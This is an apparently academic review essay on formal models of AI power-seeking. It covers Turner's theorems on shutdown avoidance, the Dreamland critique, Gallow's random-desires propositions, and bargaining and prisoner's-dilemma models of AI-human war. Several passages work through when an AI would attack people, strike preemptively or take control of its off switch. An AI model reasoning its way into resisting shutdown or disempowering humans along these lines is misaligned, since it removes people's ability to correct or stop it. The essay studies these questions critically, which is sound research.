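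A small toll changes the result in the Bit Universe. Suppose the agent is indifferent to the home region (w = 0), but the residents lock their bits away, and the agent must spend a toll of t units of energy before it can burn any of them. It gets this energy by burning t factory bits, which leaves 4 − t to set to 1. Leaving the home region alone still yields 2, so the agent attacks if the toll is 1 and refrains if the toll is 3. None of the theorems covers an attack at either toll, because the first step uses energy without returning any.

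The agent might also lose. Suppose the toll is 1 and the attack succeeds with probability p. Success yields a utility of 3. Failure leaves three factory bits, of which the agent can burn one and set one to 1, for a utility of 1. The attack's expected utility is 3p + (1 − p), which exceeds 2 only if p is greater than one half. If the residents would destroy a defeated attacker before it had set any factory bits to 1, p would have to exceed two thirds. So an agent with no concern for the residents can still have good reason to leave them alone.

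### Fighting or bargaining

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model can include other agents only if the agent being modelled has some way to predict how they will respond. Theories of war deal with such responses, and Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard bargaining model of war to AI systems with roughly human-level power. An AI side and a human side dispute resources worth 1. If they fight, the war destroys a fraction d of the resources and the winner takes the rest. The AI side wins with probability p, so fighting is worth p(1 − d) to the AI side and (1 − p)(1 − d) to the human side.

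If the two sides are equally likely to win a war that would destroy a fifth of the resources, each expects to get 0.4 of the original total by fighting. Any division that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves both at least as well off as war would. The range of acceptable deals is always as wide as d, the share that war would destroy, so if war would destroy anything and both sides agree on the odds, there is a peaceful deal that both prefer.

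The AI in this model can gain power even if it stays at peace. If its chance of winning a war is 0.9, it can hold out for at least 0.72 of the resources at stake in a peaceful settlement. The expected losses from conflict therefore give it a reason to avoid war, but much less reason to avoid acquiring resources.

Goldstein doubts that the parties would reach a deal anyway. One obstacle is that they may disagree about the odds. Suppose the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.8 and people put the AI's chance at 0.4. With d = 0.2, the AI demands at least 0.64 and people demand at least 0.48, which together exceed the whole pot. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the two sides may analyse evidence differently, and there is no record of past wars between them. Both sides would also have a motive to bluff.

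The other obstacle is that a deal may not last. Suppose there are two periods with a pot of 1 in each, and the winner of an early war keeps what remains of both. People would beat the AI in a war now with probability 0.9, but in a later one with probability only 0.1. If war destroys a fifth of each pot, fighting now is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44 to them. If they wait, they can get at most 1.28, which is the whole of the first pot and 0.28 of the second, because by then the AI can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting. So they attack first. An AI that foresees this has a reason to strike before they do.

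In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe an even less peaceful situation. They assume that companies own their AI systems, as they do under current law, and may shut down or retrain any system whose goals they dislike. Each side can either attack, meaning try to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own projects. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

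| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI and the humans face a prisoner's dilemma. If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. Accounting for conflict can therefore strengthen the case for seeking power, because an agent that expects an attack has a further reason to disarm its opponent.

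The argument depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact values. Salib and Goldstein assume that a one-sided attack is worth more to the attacker than peace, and that attacking is better than merely defending. They call these assumptions reasonable and acknowledge that other games could also represent the situation.

Their solution is trade. If AI systems could make enforceable contracts, hold property and sue for damages, the two sides could exchange things each values differently, such as computing power for a cancer cure. A promise not to attack would be worthless, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But many small exchanges could make peace so profitable that neither side would want to end it. Suppose trade adds 2,500 to each side's payoff from peace, raising it to 5,500. The AI's best response is now to ignore the humans if they ignore it, but still to attack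 if they attack. Let q be the probability that the humans attack. The AI gets 1,000q + 5,000(1 − q) on average by attacking and 5,500(1 − q) by ignoring them, so it attacks if q is greater than one third. If trade raised the payoff from peace to 9,000, the AI would attack only if q were greater than 0.8. Trade therefore raises the risk the AI will accept before it attacks, but mutual suspicion could still lead both sides to attack.

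### An agent that can win cheaply

All these deterrents weaken as the agent gets stronger. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent will trade with people while trade is the easiest way to get their resources, but they think it reasonable to assume this only if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Goldstein excludes vastly stronger systems from his analysis because models of strategic conflict don't apply when one side is that much stronger, as when humans step on anthills. Salib and Goldstein agree that an arbitrarily powerful AI would have no reason to cooperate. Such an agent would also be close to gaining the near-absolute power that Tarsney considers most tempting.

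Even an AI that is certain to win a war may lose a lot by fighting it. In the bargaining model, if the war would destroy a fifth of the pot, the AI gets 0.8 by fighting, so it would do better to let people keep a tenth. If the war would destroy only a thousandth, people could hope to keep no more than a thousandth. The losing side can also leave the winner with less by destroying what it is about to lose, as retreating armies burn crops. Salib and Goldstein therefore think that an AI would have to be extraordinarily strong to ignore what it would lose by fighting. Its weapons would have to be cheap, leave the world's resources intact and work too quickly for anyone to retaliate.

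They also argue that trade could remain worthwhile even if AI systems were better than people at every task. An AI with limited computing power might gain by leaving people to maintain the server farms while it works on something more valuable. This is the principle of comparative advantage, which shows that both sides can gain more from trading than from having nothing to do with each other. It doesn't show that the AI would gain more from trading than from taking what people have. If people use ten units of energy to provide services worth three units to the AI, and the AI could take the ten units without giving anything up, it would gain more by taking them. It would then hold back only if it had some concern for the people or the region they live in. The agent that gave the home region a weight of 0.75 spared it even though the residents couldn't defend themselves.

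## Turner's theorems: what counting reward functions does and does not show

In the Bit Universe, the agent's choice depended on a weight that came from outside the model. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid relying on such a weight. They asked how many of an agent's possible goals would make it best to keep its options open, and proved that in many environments at least half would. Most later theorems about power-seeking build on their model.

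### States, rewards and power

The model is a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards. At each step the agent is in one of finitely many states and takes an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns each state a number. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

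Suppose an agent can switch itself off or stay on. If it switches off, it passes through a powering-down state and then remains off permanently. If it stays on, it enters a hall with doors to three rooms, A, B and C, and remains permanently in whichever room it picks.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by averaging over a goal distribution, which here is a probability distribution over reward functions:

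POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the expected discounted total reward under an optimal policy that starts in state s, R(s) is the reward for s, and E is the average over the goal distribution. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and gets that reward whatever it does next. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

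Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, say the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An agent that is powering down will get the reward for being off at every later step, so its power is the mean of one draw, 1/2. An agent in the hall can choose the best of three draws, which has a mean of 3/4. By this measure, staying on is more power-seeking than switching off.

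Staying on is also usually optimal. A very patient agent cares only about where it ends up. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are rooms, so staying on is optimal with probability 75 per cent. For an agent with γ close to 0, which cares only about the next state, the probability is 50 per cent.

If the reward functions are value hypotheses, the average of V* in the power formula matches the left-hand term of the formula for the value of asking. A state's power is then how much the state is worth to an agent that will learn its goal on arriving there.

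Asking questions can also be useful when the majority is 75 per cent. Suppose a patient agent has four equally likely hypotheses about its reward function, each giving a reward of 1 to a different end state and 0 to the rest. If it never learns which is true, it can expect an average reward of 0.25 wherever it goes. If it can ask only after reaching the hall, it should stay on and can expect 0.75. If it asks at the fork, it gets 1.

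### What "most reward functions" means

The figure of 75 per cent depends on the goal distribution. Turner and colleagues point out that if every reward function in the distribution rewarded only the off state, being off would give the agent the most power. To avoid picking a distribution, they take any reward function and count the ways of rearranging its rewards among the states.

Suppose the four end states have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards, and in 18 of them the 4 goes to a room. Staying on is therefore optimal for a patient agent in three quarters of the assignments.

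The formal definition sets a lower threshold than three quarters. An inequality holds "for most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its distinct rearrangements satisfy the inequality as satisfy its reverse. Ties count for neither side. For example, a reward function that gives every state the same reward has only one arrangement, and all options tie under it. The definition also applies to goal distributions, where each rearrangement is applied to every reward function in the distribution.

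With this definition, Turner and colleagues prove two main results. The options theorem holds at every discount rate. Suppose an agent can take action a or action b, and swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every future open to it after b into one open to it after a. Then a leads to at least as much power as b for most reward functions, provided the agent can't return after b to the state where it made the choice. Action a is also optimal at least as often as b, provided the agent can reach the states beyond that choice only by taking one of these two actions.

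At our fork, we can swap the labels "powering down" and "hall", and the labels "off" and "room A". The one future in which the agent switches off then becomes the future in which it goes to room A. If a reward function makes switching off better than every room, the same swap applied to its rewards makes room A better than switching off. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so the reward functions that favour switching off cannot outnumber those that favour a room.

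The long-run theorem covers patient agents, which care only about the long-run share of time they spend in each state. Suppose one set of long-run patterns contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither set shares states with any other pattern that could be best. Then, for most reward functions, the first set is at least as likely as the second to include an optimal pattern. The routes no longer have to match, so the theorem would still apply if the hall lay at the end of a long corridor.

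Patient agents therefore tend to avoid any given end state, such as being off. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, where the game ends if a ghost catches the player. A player who survives can still reach thousands of other long-run patterns, so most reward functions favour survival, even though most of them do not resemble the game's own scoring.

### Agents that do not optimise

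Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the argument works for retargetable decision procedures, even if they aren't optimal. A procedure is retargetable if, whenever one setting of a parameter leads to the smaller set of outcomes, a systematic change of setting leads to the larger set instead. In one of their examples, which doesn't involve goals, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6. The procedure picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to B. The result doesn't apply to a procedure that picks A whatever its parameter, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

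This extension matters for proposals to make agents safer by making them less ambitious. Suppose the same four end states are given the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 in random order. An agent that picks at random among end states worth at least 3 will end up off only a quarter of the time, and so will an agent that seeks the lowest reward. An agent that picks its actions at random, however, switches itself off at the fork half the time. Krakovna and Kramár have since extended the approach to trained agents.

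### Where having more options does not settle the choice

Even in this model, the optimal action is not always the one that leads to more power. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of independent, identically distributed rewards. A critic made a similar point in an online discussion with the example of a car on a one-way street. Suppose the street has four stops, and at each one the car can either park for good or drive on. The last stop represents being off. With uniform rewards and a very patient agent, the figures are:

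| Current stop | Power | Probability that driving on is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 (off) | 1/2 | – |

Driving on always reduces power, because the car can't return to the stop it leaves. Yet driving on is usually optimal at the first two stops, because the agent gives up a lower-reward option to reach a higher-reward one. Turner replied that the street still fits the long-run theorem, since three quarters of the agents that start at stop 1 end up somewhere other than the last stop. But the example shows that an agent can tend to avoid being off without tending to choose the option that leaves it with more power at each step.

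Turner and colleagues recommend applying their results to forks where the two futures share no long-run pattern and one contains a copy of the other. At such a fork, the action that gives the agent more power also tends to be optimal. Shutdown creates such a fork if an agent that is turned off can never leave that state.

If an agent can step between two states in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the difference is at most 0.01, so on this measure the agent has little reason to care which of the two states it is in.

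Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it would reduce the robot's options. A critic answered that for every reward function that makes an intact vase better, swapping "intact" and "broken" gives one that makes a broken vase better, and that many other reward functions don't depend on the vase. Turner replied that the claim is only about breaking the vase straight away, since a robot that leaves it intact can still break it later. This is a fair defence, but it shows that the claim is limited, because it would hold even if every robot left the vase intact at first and half of them later broke it.

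Chance complicates the count further. Suppose the agent can't choose among the rooms, and a random draw sends it to A, B or C with equal probability. Staying on still leads to three possible end states, but the power of being in the hall falls from 3/4 to 1/2, the same as powering down. For some reward functions, the count now favours powering down. Suppose an agent values three of the four end states at 1 and the other at 0. In three of the four possible arrangements of these values, being off is worth 1 and staying on is worth 2/3 on average, so the agent powers down. Extra outcomes therefore add to an agent's power only if it can choose between them.

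The same problem can arise in Pac-Man. If a ghost moves at random, there may be no policy that guarantees a particular final configuration. A player who dies now gets one configuration for certain, and a surviving player's possible futures may contain no copy of that certain outcome. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can make their conditions hard to meet. However, the conclusion can still be true where neither theorem applies. For example, if our agent could rule out one room and was then sent to one of the other two by a coin toss, staying on would be optimal with a probability of 62.5 per cent under uniform rewards.

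### What counts as a state

Another objection is based on adding a complete record of the agent's past actions to every state. The record changes nothing else about the environment, but different histories can no longer lead to the same state, so the states form a tree. If the agent has the same number of actions in every state, the tree branches equally everywhere, and every state has the same power when rewards are independent and identically distributed.

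For example, suppose an agent chooses between two buttons three times. The first button switches it off, but the log keeps recording its choices after that. Four of the eight possible logs begin with switching off and four with staying on. If we draw a random reward for each complete log, switching off and staying on are each optimal half the time.

Turner accepted the mathematics but thought it had little bearing on realistic goals. A random reward function over logs might reward pressing the buttons in some arbitrary order. Goals that depend only on which room the agent is in are a tiny fraction of the reward functions over logs, and for them the probability is still 75 per cent. He also thought it artificial for a log to keep recording the choices of an agent that could no longer affect anything, which a security camera would not do. The critic replied that the world might contain such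 a record anyway. If the world's laws are deterministic and reversible, someone who knew its complete present state could usually work out the agent's past actions.

Counting reward functions can't settle whether most goals favour acquiring power, because the count depends on how finely we divide the world into states. We also need to know which differences between states would be relevant to a real goal.

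Turner later addressed this problem himself. Designers don't reward each of a trillion states separately. They reward features such as dots eaten or touchdowns scored, and nobody would write down most rearrangements of such an objective. In one of his examples, going left leads to two end states that both contain a triangle, and going right leads to three that each contain a circle or a star. If the reward depends only on the shape, two thirds of the ways to rearrange the three shapes' rewards favour going right, whereas the general theorems guarantee only half.

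In other cases the symmetry disappears. Suppose going right ends at the coordinates (1, 1) and going left ends at (−1, −1), and the reward is a weighted sum of the two coordinates. With weights of 2 and 1, going right yields 3 and going left yields −3, and swapping the weights leaves both rewards the same. If both weights are negative, the agent goes left, whichever order they are in. Rearranging the weights never turns a goal that favours one direction into one that favours the other, so what the agent does depends on which signs its designers are likely to choose.

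Considering only realistic objectives can also strengthen the claim that most goals favour acquiring power. In a strategy game where the reward is a weighted sum of the resources an agent holds at the end, any positive weight gives the agent a reason to survive and gather that resource. If every weight were negative, the agent would have a reason to discard its resources, but hardly anyone who wants a useful player would choose such weights.

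### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the theorems' dependence on states to argue that, if they did identify a threat, it would be easy to remove. Designers could replace the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the futures available there include a copy of those available by staying on, so entering it is at least as good as staying on for most reward functions.

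Suppose switching off at our fork leads to a Dreamland of nine states, and the agent can stay in any of them. There are now 12 possible end states, so with independent, identically distributed rewards a patient agent enters Dreamland with 75 per cent probability. With 997 dream states the probability is 99.7 per cent. Dreamland is easy to enlarge, since a 40-bit counter has over a trillion states.

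Defenders could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers could contain dangerous agents by telling them about it. Defenders could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are all much alike and treat them as one. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but he thinks it gives up the kind of argument that made shutdown look unattractive, which relied on the off state being only one state among many.

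The work on features suggests a way to save part of the argument. If an agent's goal concerns the outside world, all the dream states have the same relevant features, so they count as one outcome. A defender can therefore count only the outcomes that plausible goals distinguish. This gives sensible results in Dreamland, but it requires knowing first which goals are plausible, which the theorems don't establish.

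A defender can also reply, without mentioning features, that an agent that stays on might later be able to enter Dreamland or build a larger one. Staying on would then keep open everything that Dreamland offers and more. This reply works against a small Dreamland in a rich world, but the choice is then no longer a simple fork, because the two futures overlap.

### Rearranged values

Thorstad's deeper objection is that we learn little about any actual agent by counting rearrangements. He uses an environment from Turner and colleagues with eight states: an off state, a starting point, and two rooms, each with an entrance and two further states. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either of the further states. In the left-hand room, it can stay in only one, though it can keep alternating between the two.

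Thorstad's agent values these states at (3, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 1). The off state is worth 3, the starting point and both entrances 0, each further state on the left 2, and each further state on the right 1. This agent switches itself off. Swapping the first and last numbers gives (1, 0, 0, 2, 2, 0, 1, 3), and an agent with those values goes right. Swapping the first and fourth numbers in the original list gives (2, 0, 0, 3, 2, 0, 1, 1), and an agent with those values goes left.

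There are 1,680 distinct ways to arrange these numbers. For a patient agent, switching off is the single best option in 321 of them (19 per cent), ties for best in 149, and is worse than some alternative in the remaining 1,210, so the counting claim is clearly true here.

But the agent acts on the values it has, and the 1,210 other arrangements play no part in its reasoning. Thorstad considers the most natural argument that they are still relevant, which is that the agent could easily have had one of the other sets of values. If most of those sets favour staying on, an agent willing to switch off has its values by luck, and designers who train many agents should expect most to resist being switched off.

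He answers with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he came close to having the swapped values. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and a crime is the best option in 18 of them. Yet having more crimes available didn't make him much more likely to become a criminal. Upbringing doesn't assign values at random, and neither does a training process that is any good at teaching them.

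Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They note that some arrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Their conclusion about an arbitrary reward function is meant for someone with no prior information, though they add that good rewards may still be hard to specify. In his earlier paper, Thorstad replies that results based on so few assumptions about designers show at most that designers should use some judgement.

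Defenders can give a better answer using the retargetability result. If changing the objective in a training process redirects the trained agent, then the rearrangements correspond to mistakes that designers could make. This explains how the other values might arise, but not how likely they are.

The likelihoods can outweigh the count. At our original fork, 6 of the 24 arrangements of the rewards 4, 3, 2 and 1 favour switching off. If training makes each of these 100 times as likely as each of the others, the probability that the agent switches off is 600/618, or about 97 per cent. With a million rooms instead of three, the same factor of 100 gives a probability of only about 0.01 per cent. A large number of bad outcomes would therefore matter if training had to rule them out one at a time, but much less if the agent learned general values. An aversion to hurting people, for example, rules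 out robbery, blackmail and murder all at once.

### From staying on to disempowering people

Thorstad argues that even if an agent wants to avoid being shut down, this doesn't establish the catastrophic pursuit claim. In the usual argument for danger, resistance to shutdown explains why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try to in the first place.

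Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they present this as an extrapolation from their theorems. They say they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek power in their sense would disempower others. Their model doesn't represent people separately and includes their reactions only as part of the environment.

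A defender of the conjecture could argue that an agent needs as many resources as possible to protect its options. Thorstad replies, drawing on Gallow, that disempowering people could remove options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Even an agent that values its options need not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. An agent could also avoid being shut down in many other ways, such as making itself useful or copying itself to other machines, and the theorems do not rank these strategies against taking over.

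Turner's theorems also define power too broadly to show that agents seeking it would disempower people. An agent has power in this sense if it is well placed to get what it wants. An agent that wanted to drink green tea or save the whales could seek such power, and so could one that switched itself off because it valued that most. Thorstad compares this with three senses of human disempowerment that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes: others hold illegitimate power over people, people lose the ability to build flourishing lives, or they lose their influence over the direction of civilisation. None of these follows from an agent having power in Turner's sense.

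Defenders can fairly answer that wanting to stay on is still a problem. If people control the off switch, an agent that wants to be certain of staying on has a reason to take that control away from them. People would then lose power, including a safeguard against everything else the agent might do.

### Turner's later assessment

Turner and colleagues said in the original paper that their results do not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power. They cautioned that the theorems assume an agent that can observe the whole state and follows an optimal policy, whereas agents in real tasks often can't observe everything and learned policies are rarely optimal.

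Turner, the lead author, later became much more critical. In a memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he called both theorem papers "irrelevant counting arguments" and said he had misdirected thousands of hours to proving such results. He traced the mistake to the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that try to maximise reward. In the training methods he discusses, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network. A high reward makes the behaviour that preceded it more likely, but the network need not learn to pursue reward. An optimal policy for the reward function may therefore be a poor guide to what the trained system will do.

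The memo uses an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope to show how counting can go wrong. Networks trained on a sample of four-digit addition problems learn to add, even though almost all the functions that fit the sample perfectly give wrong answers to most other problems. Counting these functions equally would lead us to predict that a network will memorise the sample and fail elsewhere. That prediction is wrong because training finds some functions far more readily than others.

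The example shows that we cannot directly infer "training will probably produce this property" from "most functions have it". A better argument would have to estimate what share of possible network settings leads to each kind of behaviour. In an exchange that the memo reports, the researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid but said that his counting arguments had always been about something else, such as network settings. Turner doubted that anyone understood those settings well enough to make such an argument work.

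Turner still thought the theorems were informative about agents that choose plans by how much they value the outcomes, because changing such an agent's values would change its choices. The memo also leaves out systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously. A reader asked about training a system for a long time on rich tasks that reward outcomes, until it learns to pursue its goals in many circumstances. Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea, though it was still not obvious to him that it would lead to disaster by default.

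## Randomly drawn desires in a single decision

Gallow assumes a particular distribution over goals and works out what a rational agent with goals drawn from it would do. Turner and colleagues avoided having to choose a distribution by counting rearrangements.

The agent is again Sia, but now nobody knows what Sia wants. To test Bostrom's argument, Gallow grants that Sia has desires and that, unless someone designs them carefully, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. He thinks both points are open to doubt, because plenty of technology does its job without wanting anything, and training an agent for a task might make it more likely to want to perform that task. He then considers a decision with n available acts. If Sia has a better than 1/n chance of choosing a particular act, he counts that act as a convergent means, though only in a weak sense.

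### What Sia could want

Gallow represents Sia's desires by a number D(W) for every world W. A world here is a complete history, from the beginning of time to the end, and the number is higher the better that history satisfies Sia. Worlds in which Sia dies early or never exists have numbers too, so Sia can want to be destroyed. Let P_A(W) be the probability Sia gives to W on the supposition that it performs act A. The expected utility of A is then

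Σ_W P_A(W) · D(W)

Proposition 1 is that if two acts, A and B, have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each. The proof uses a set of worlds that A makes more probable than B does. Suppose the probability of reaching this set is 0.6 under A and 0.5 under B. If every world in the set is worth 10 and every other world 0, A has an expected utility of 6 and B has 5. Any two numbers work if the worlds in the set get the higher one. This doesn't refute the thesis of instrumental convergence, which concerns what agents are likely to do.

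An act can also beat each of its rivals under some desires without ever being the best act available. Suppose Sia can bring about sunshine, rain or snow, or press a button that picks one of the three at random. If sunshine is worth 9, rain 3 and snow 0, the button is worth their average, 4, which is more than rain or snow but less than sunshine. No desires about the weather make the button better than all three, because an average can't exceed the highest number in it.

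Gallow calls this a "small world" decision, meaning that some world could follow from more than one act. In a "grand world" decision, each world includes the act that Sia performs, so no world can follow from two acts. Sunshine by choice and sunshine by button are then separate worlds, and Sia may prefer one to the other, for example because Sia likes surprises. Proposition 2 is that in a grand world decision, every available act is uniquely best under infinitely many desires. We can construct such desires for any act by assigning a high number to every world in which Sia performs it and a low number to the rest.

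From here on, Gallow mostly assumes grand world decisions, because those are the ones real agents face. If Sia loves calculating the digits of pi, it might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to repurpose humanity's atoms. A model that left out Sia's own acts would exclude that preference.

Tarsney leaves preferences about acts out of the model but considers what they would change. Some agents might have a strong aversion to seeking power, so nobody could be certain that a random agent would seek it. But if we know nothing about the agent, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, and a tendency to seek power could survive. For example, suppose the results of seeking power are worth 1 more to an agent than the results of refraining, and its feelings about the two acts are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent then seeks power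 with a probability of 76 per cent. This calculation adds the agent's feeling about each act to the value of that act's results. Gallow's conditions on random desires are more radical, because under them the value of sunshine by choice gives no information about the value of sunshine by button.

### Even odds between any two acts

Gallow has three main conditions for a random draw of desires:

- Equal means. The expected value of D(W) is the same number, μ, for every world.
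- Symmetry. Each world is as likely to be worth at least μ + x as it is to be worth at most μ − x.
- Independence. Learning how well some worlds satisfy Sia's desires tells us nothing about how well other worlds do.

Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* assumes finitely many worlds, so all three conditions are met if the strength of the agent's desire for each world is drawn independently from the same bell curve. A reader of the draft suspected that no distribution could meet them if the set of worlds were unbounded.

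Proposition 3 is that, under these conditions, Sia is just as likely to prefer A to B as to prefer B to A. Gallow proves this with characteristic functions, a tool from probability theory, but a simple example conveys the idea. Suppose that values are measured from μ, so that the mean is 0, and that A leads to world 1 for certain while B leads to world 2 or world 3 with equal probability. One possible draw gives the three worlds values of 4, 1 and 3, so A is worth 4 and B is worth 2. Reversing the signs gives −4, −1 and −3, so A is worth −4 and B is worth −2. Symmetry and independence make these two draws equally likely. Every draw that favours A can be paired in this way with one that favours B, so the two preferences are equally likely.

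The result holds in both small and grand world decisions, however elaborate the acts are. If Sia must either seize a power station or dance the Macarena, there is a 50 per cent probability that her randomly drawn desires favour seizing the power station. At the fork in Turner's model, staying on was optimal 75 per cent of the time because the agent could still choose among three rooms afterwards, whereas a single decision has no later choices.

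Proposition 3 depends on the symmetry condition. If each world is instead independently worth 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, the certain act A is better than the coin toss B in 17.1 per cent of cases, B is better in 9.9 per cent, and they tie in the rest. Lowering the probability to 0.5 restores the symmetry, and each act is then better in 37.5 per cent of cases. Proposition 3 therefore fails for an agent that is content with nearly every world, even if its desires about different worlds are independent.

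If an agent is uncertain what its principals want, and its hypotheses about value meet Gallow's conditions, it has good reason to ask them. Suppose it must choose between two acts whose results are known, and the value of each result is drawn independently from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation 1. If it chooses without asking, its expected value is μ for either act. If it asks first and then takes the better act, its expected value is about μ + 0.56.

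### Three or more acts

Even odds between every pair do not imply that Sia is equally likely to choose each of three acts. To show this, Gallow adds the assumption that the values of all worlds are independent draws from the same bell curve, with standard deviation σ. The expected utility of an act is a weighted average of these draws. Its own standard deviation is σ times the magnitude of the act's probability distribution, which Gallow defines as

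‖P_A‖ = √(Σ_W P_A(W)²)

The more an act leaves to chance, the smaller its magnitude. An act that leads to one world for certain has a magnitude of √(1²) = 1. The magnitude is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 for an act that could lead to either of two equally likely worlds, and 0.5 for an act that could lead to any of four.

The average of many independent draws tends to be close to μ, because the high and low values cancel out. So an act that leaves a lot to chance rarely has a very high or very low expected utility. This makes no difference when Sia has only two acts to choose from. When there are more, the best act usually has an unusually high expected utility, and acts with more certain results are more likely to have an expected utility that high. They are also more likely to be the worst act. Proposition 4 is that, in a grand world decision with desires drawn from a common bell curve, Sia is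 more likely to choose an act the less it leaves to chance.

Gallow illustrates the proposition with three acts that Sia chooses with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. These are the probabilities for acts with one, two and four equally likely results, respectively. So a fourfold difference in the number of possible results changes the probability that Sia chooses an act by only nine percentage points.

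Under Proposition 5, in a grand world decision with n acts, Sia chooses any given act with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. An act has a higher expected utility than its first rival half the time. When it does, its expected utility is more likely to be high, so it has at least an even chance of exceeding the next rival's too. An act with very many equally likely results comes very close to the bound. Its expected utility is almost exactly μ, so among three acts Sia chooses it only when both rivals fall below μ, which happens a quarter of the time.

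Proposition 3 also implies that in a one-off decision under Gallow's conditions, the probability that Sia chooses any one act is at most 50 per cent, however many acts there are and whatever they do. To be the best act available, A must at least beat B, and it does that only half the time.

### Resources and predictability

The bias towards certainty would support Bostrom's view if gathering resources and inventing technology left less to chance than the alternatives, but Gallow sees no reason to think they do. Sia can't foresee which choices it will make once it is smarter, so improving its own mind seems to leave more to chance. If Sia is a novel and disruptive agent, keeping itself alive may make history less predictable than ending its life would.

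A reader of the draft thought that Sia would at least find the world more predictable without people in it, and still thought so after someone else objected that many agents act in predictable ways. Gallow answers that what matters is how much the attempt to remove people leaves to chance, which depends on how they respond at each stage, and not how predictable the world would be without them. His answer is right for an attempt that people could resist. It has less force if Sia could win so quickly that nobody had time to respond, because then only the aftermath would be uncertain.

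Even if the bias did favour attacking people, an attack could still be unlikely. Gallow notes that someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, because people favour round numbers, but is not at all likely to pick either. Similarly, Sia could be somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being likely to do it. This is a sound reply to anyone who argues from a small bias to a probable catastrophe. However, it concerns one fully specified act, and many different acts can involve gaining power. Sia could be very likely to choose one or another of them even if each is unlikely.

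### Should Sia value similar worlds similarly?

Several readers of the draft objected to the independence condition. They argued that worlds share features, so an agent that likes one world will probably like others that resemble it. One reader suggested using a Gaussian process instead, a way of drawing random functions that usually assign similar values to similar inputs.

Independence has the odd implication that an irrelevant coin toss can make Sia less likely to choose an act. If the act that Sia chose 38 per cent of the time also causes a coin toss that affects nothing else, it has two equally likely results. Its magnitude then falls to 0.71, and the probability that Sia chooses it falls to about 35 per cent. This makes sense only if Sia's attitude to the world with heads is unrelated to its attitude to the otherwise identical world with tails. Thorstad relied on a similar idea about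 Dreamland, where a sophisticated agent would value the dream states similarly.

Proposition 3 still holds despite this objection, because the mirror argument requires only that each complete draw be as likely as its mirror image. A Gaussian process with the same mean everywhere meets that requirement. But correlated desires can greatly change the results when there are more than two acts.

For example, Sia might be able to raise or lower either the temperature or the brightness of a room, by 1 unit with a weak tool or by 10 units with a strong one. Sia then has eight possible acts, four with each tool, and each is certain to lead to a different world. The table shows how often Sia's favourite act uses the strong tool.

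| Sia's desires | Probability that Sia uses the strong tool |
|---|---|
| The values of all eight results are independent | 50% |
| The four small changes have almost the same value, and the rest is independent | 80% |
| The four large changes have almost the same value, and the rest is independent | 20% |
| Value rises or falls in proportion to the change in each feature | 100% |

If the values are independent, each act has a one in eight chance of being best, so the strong tool's acts together have a one in two chance. In the second row, Sia hardly notices small changes, so the weak tool effectively offers one result and the strong tool offers four. The best of those five comes from the strong tool four times out of five. The third row fits a case where the strong tool wrecks the room however Sia uses it, so its four results are much alike.

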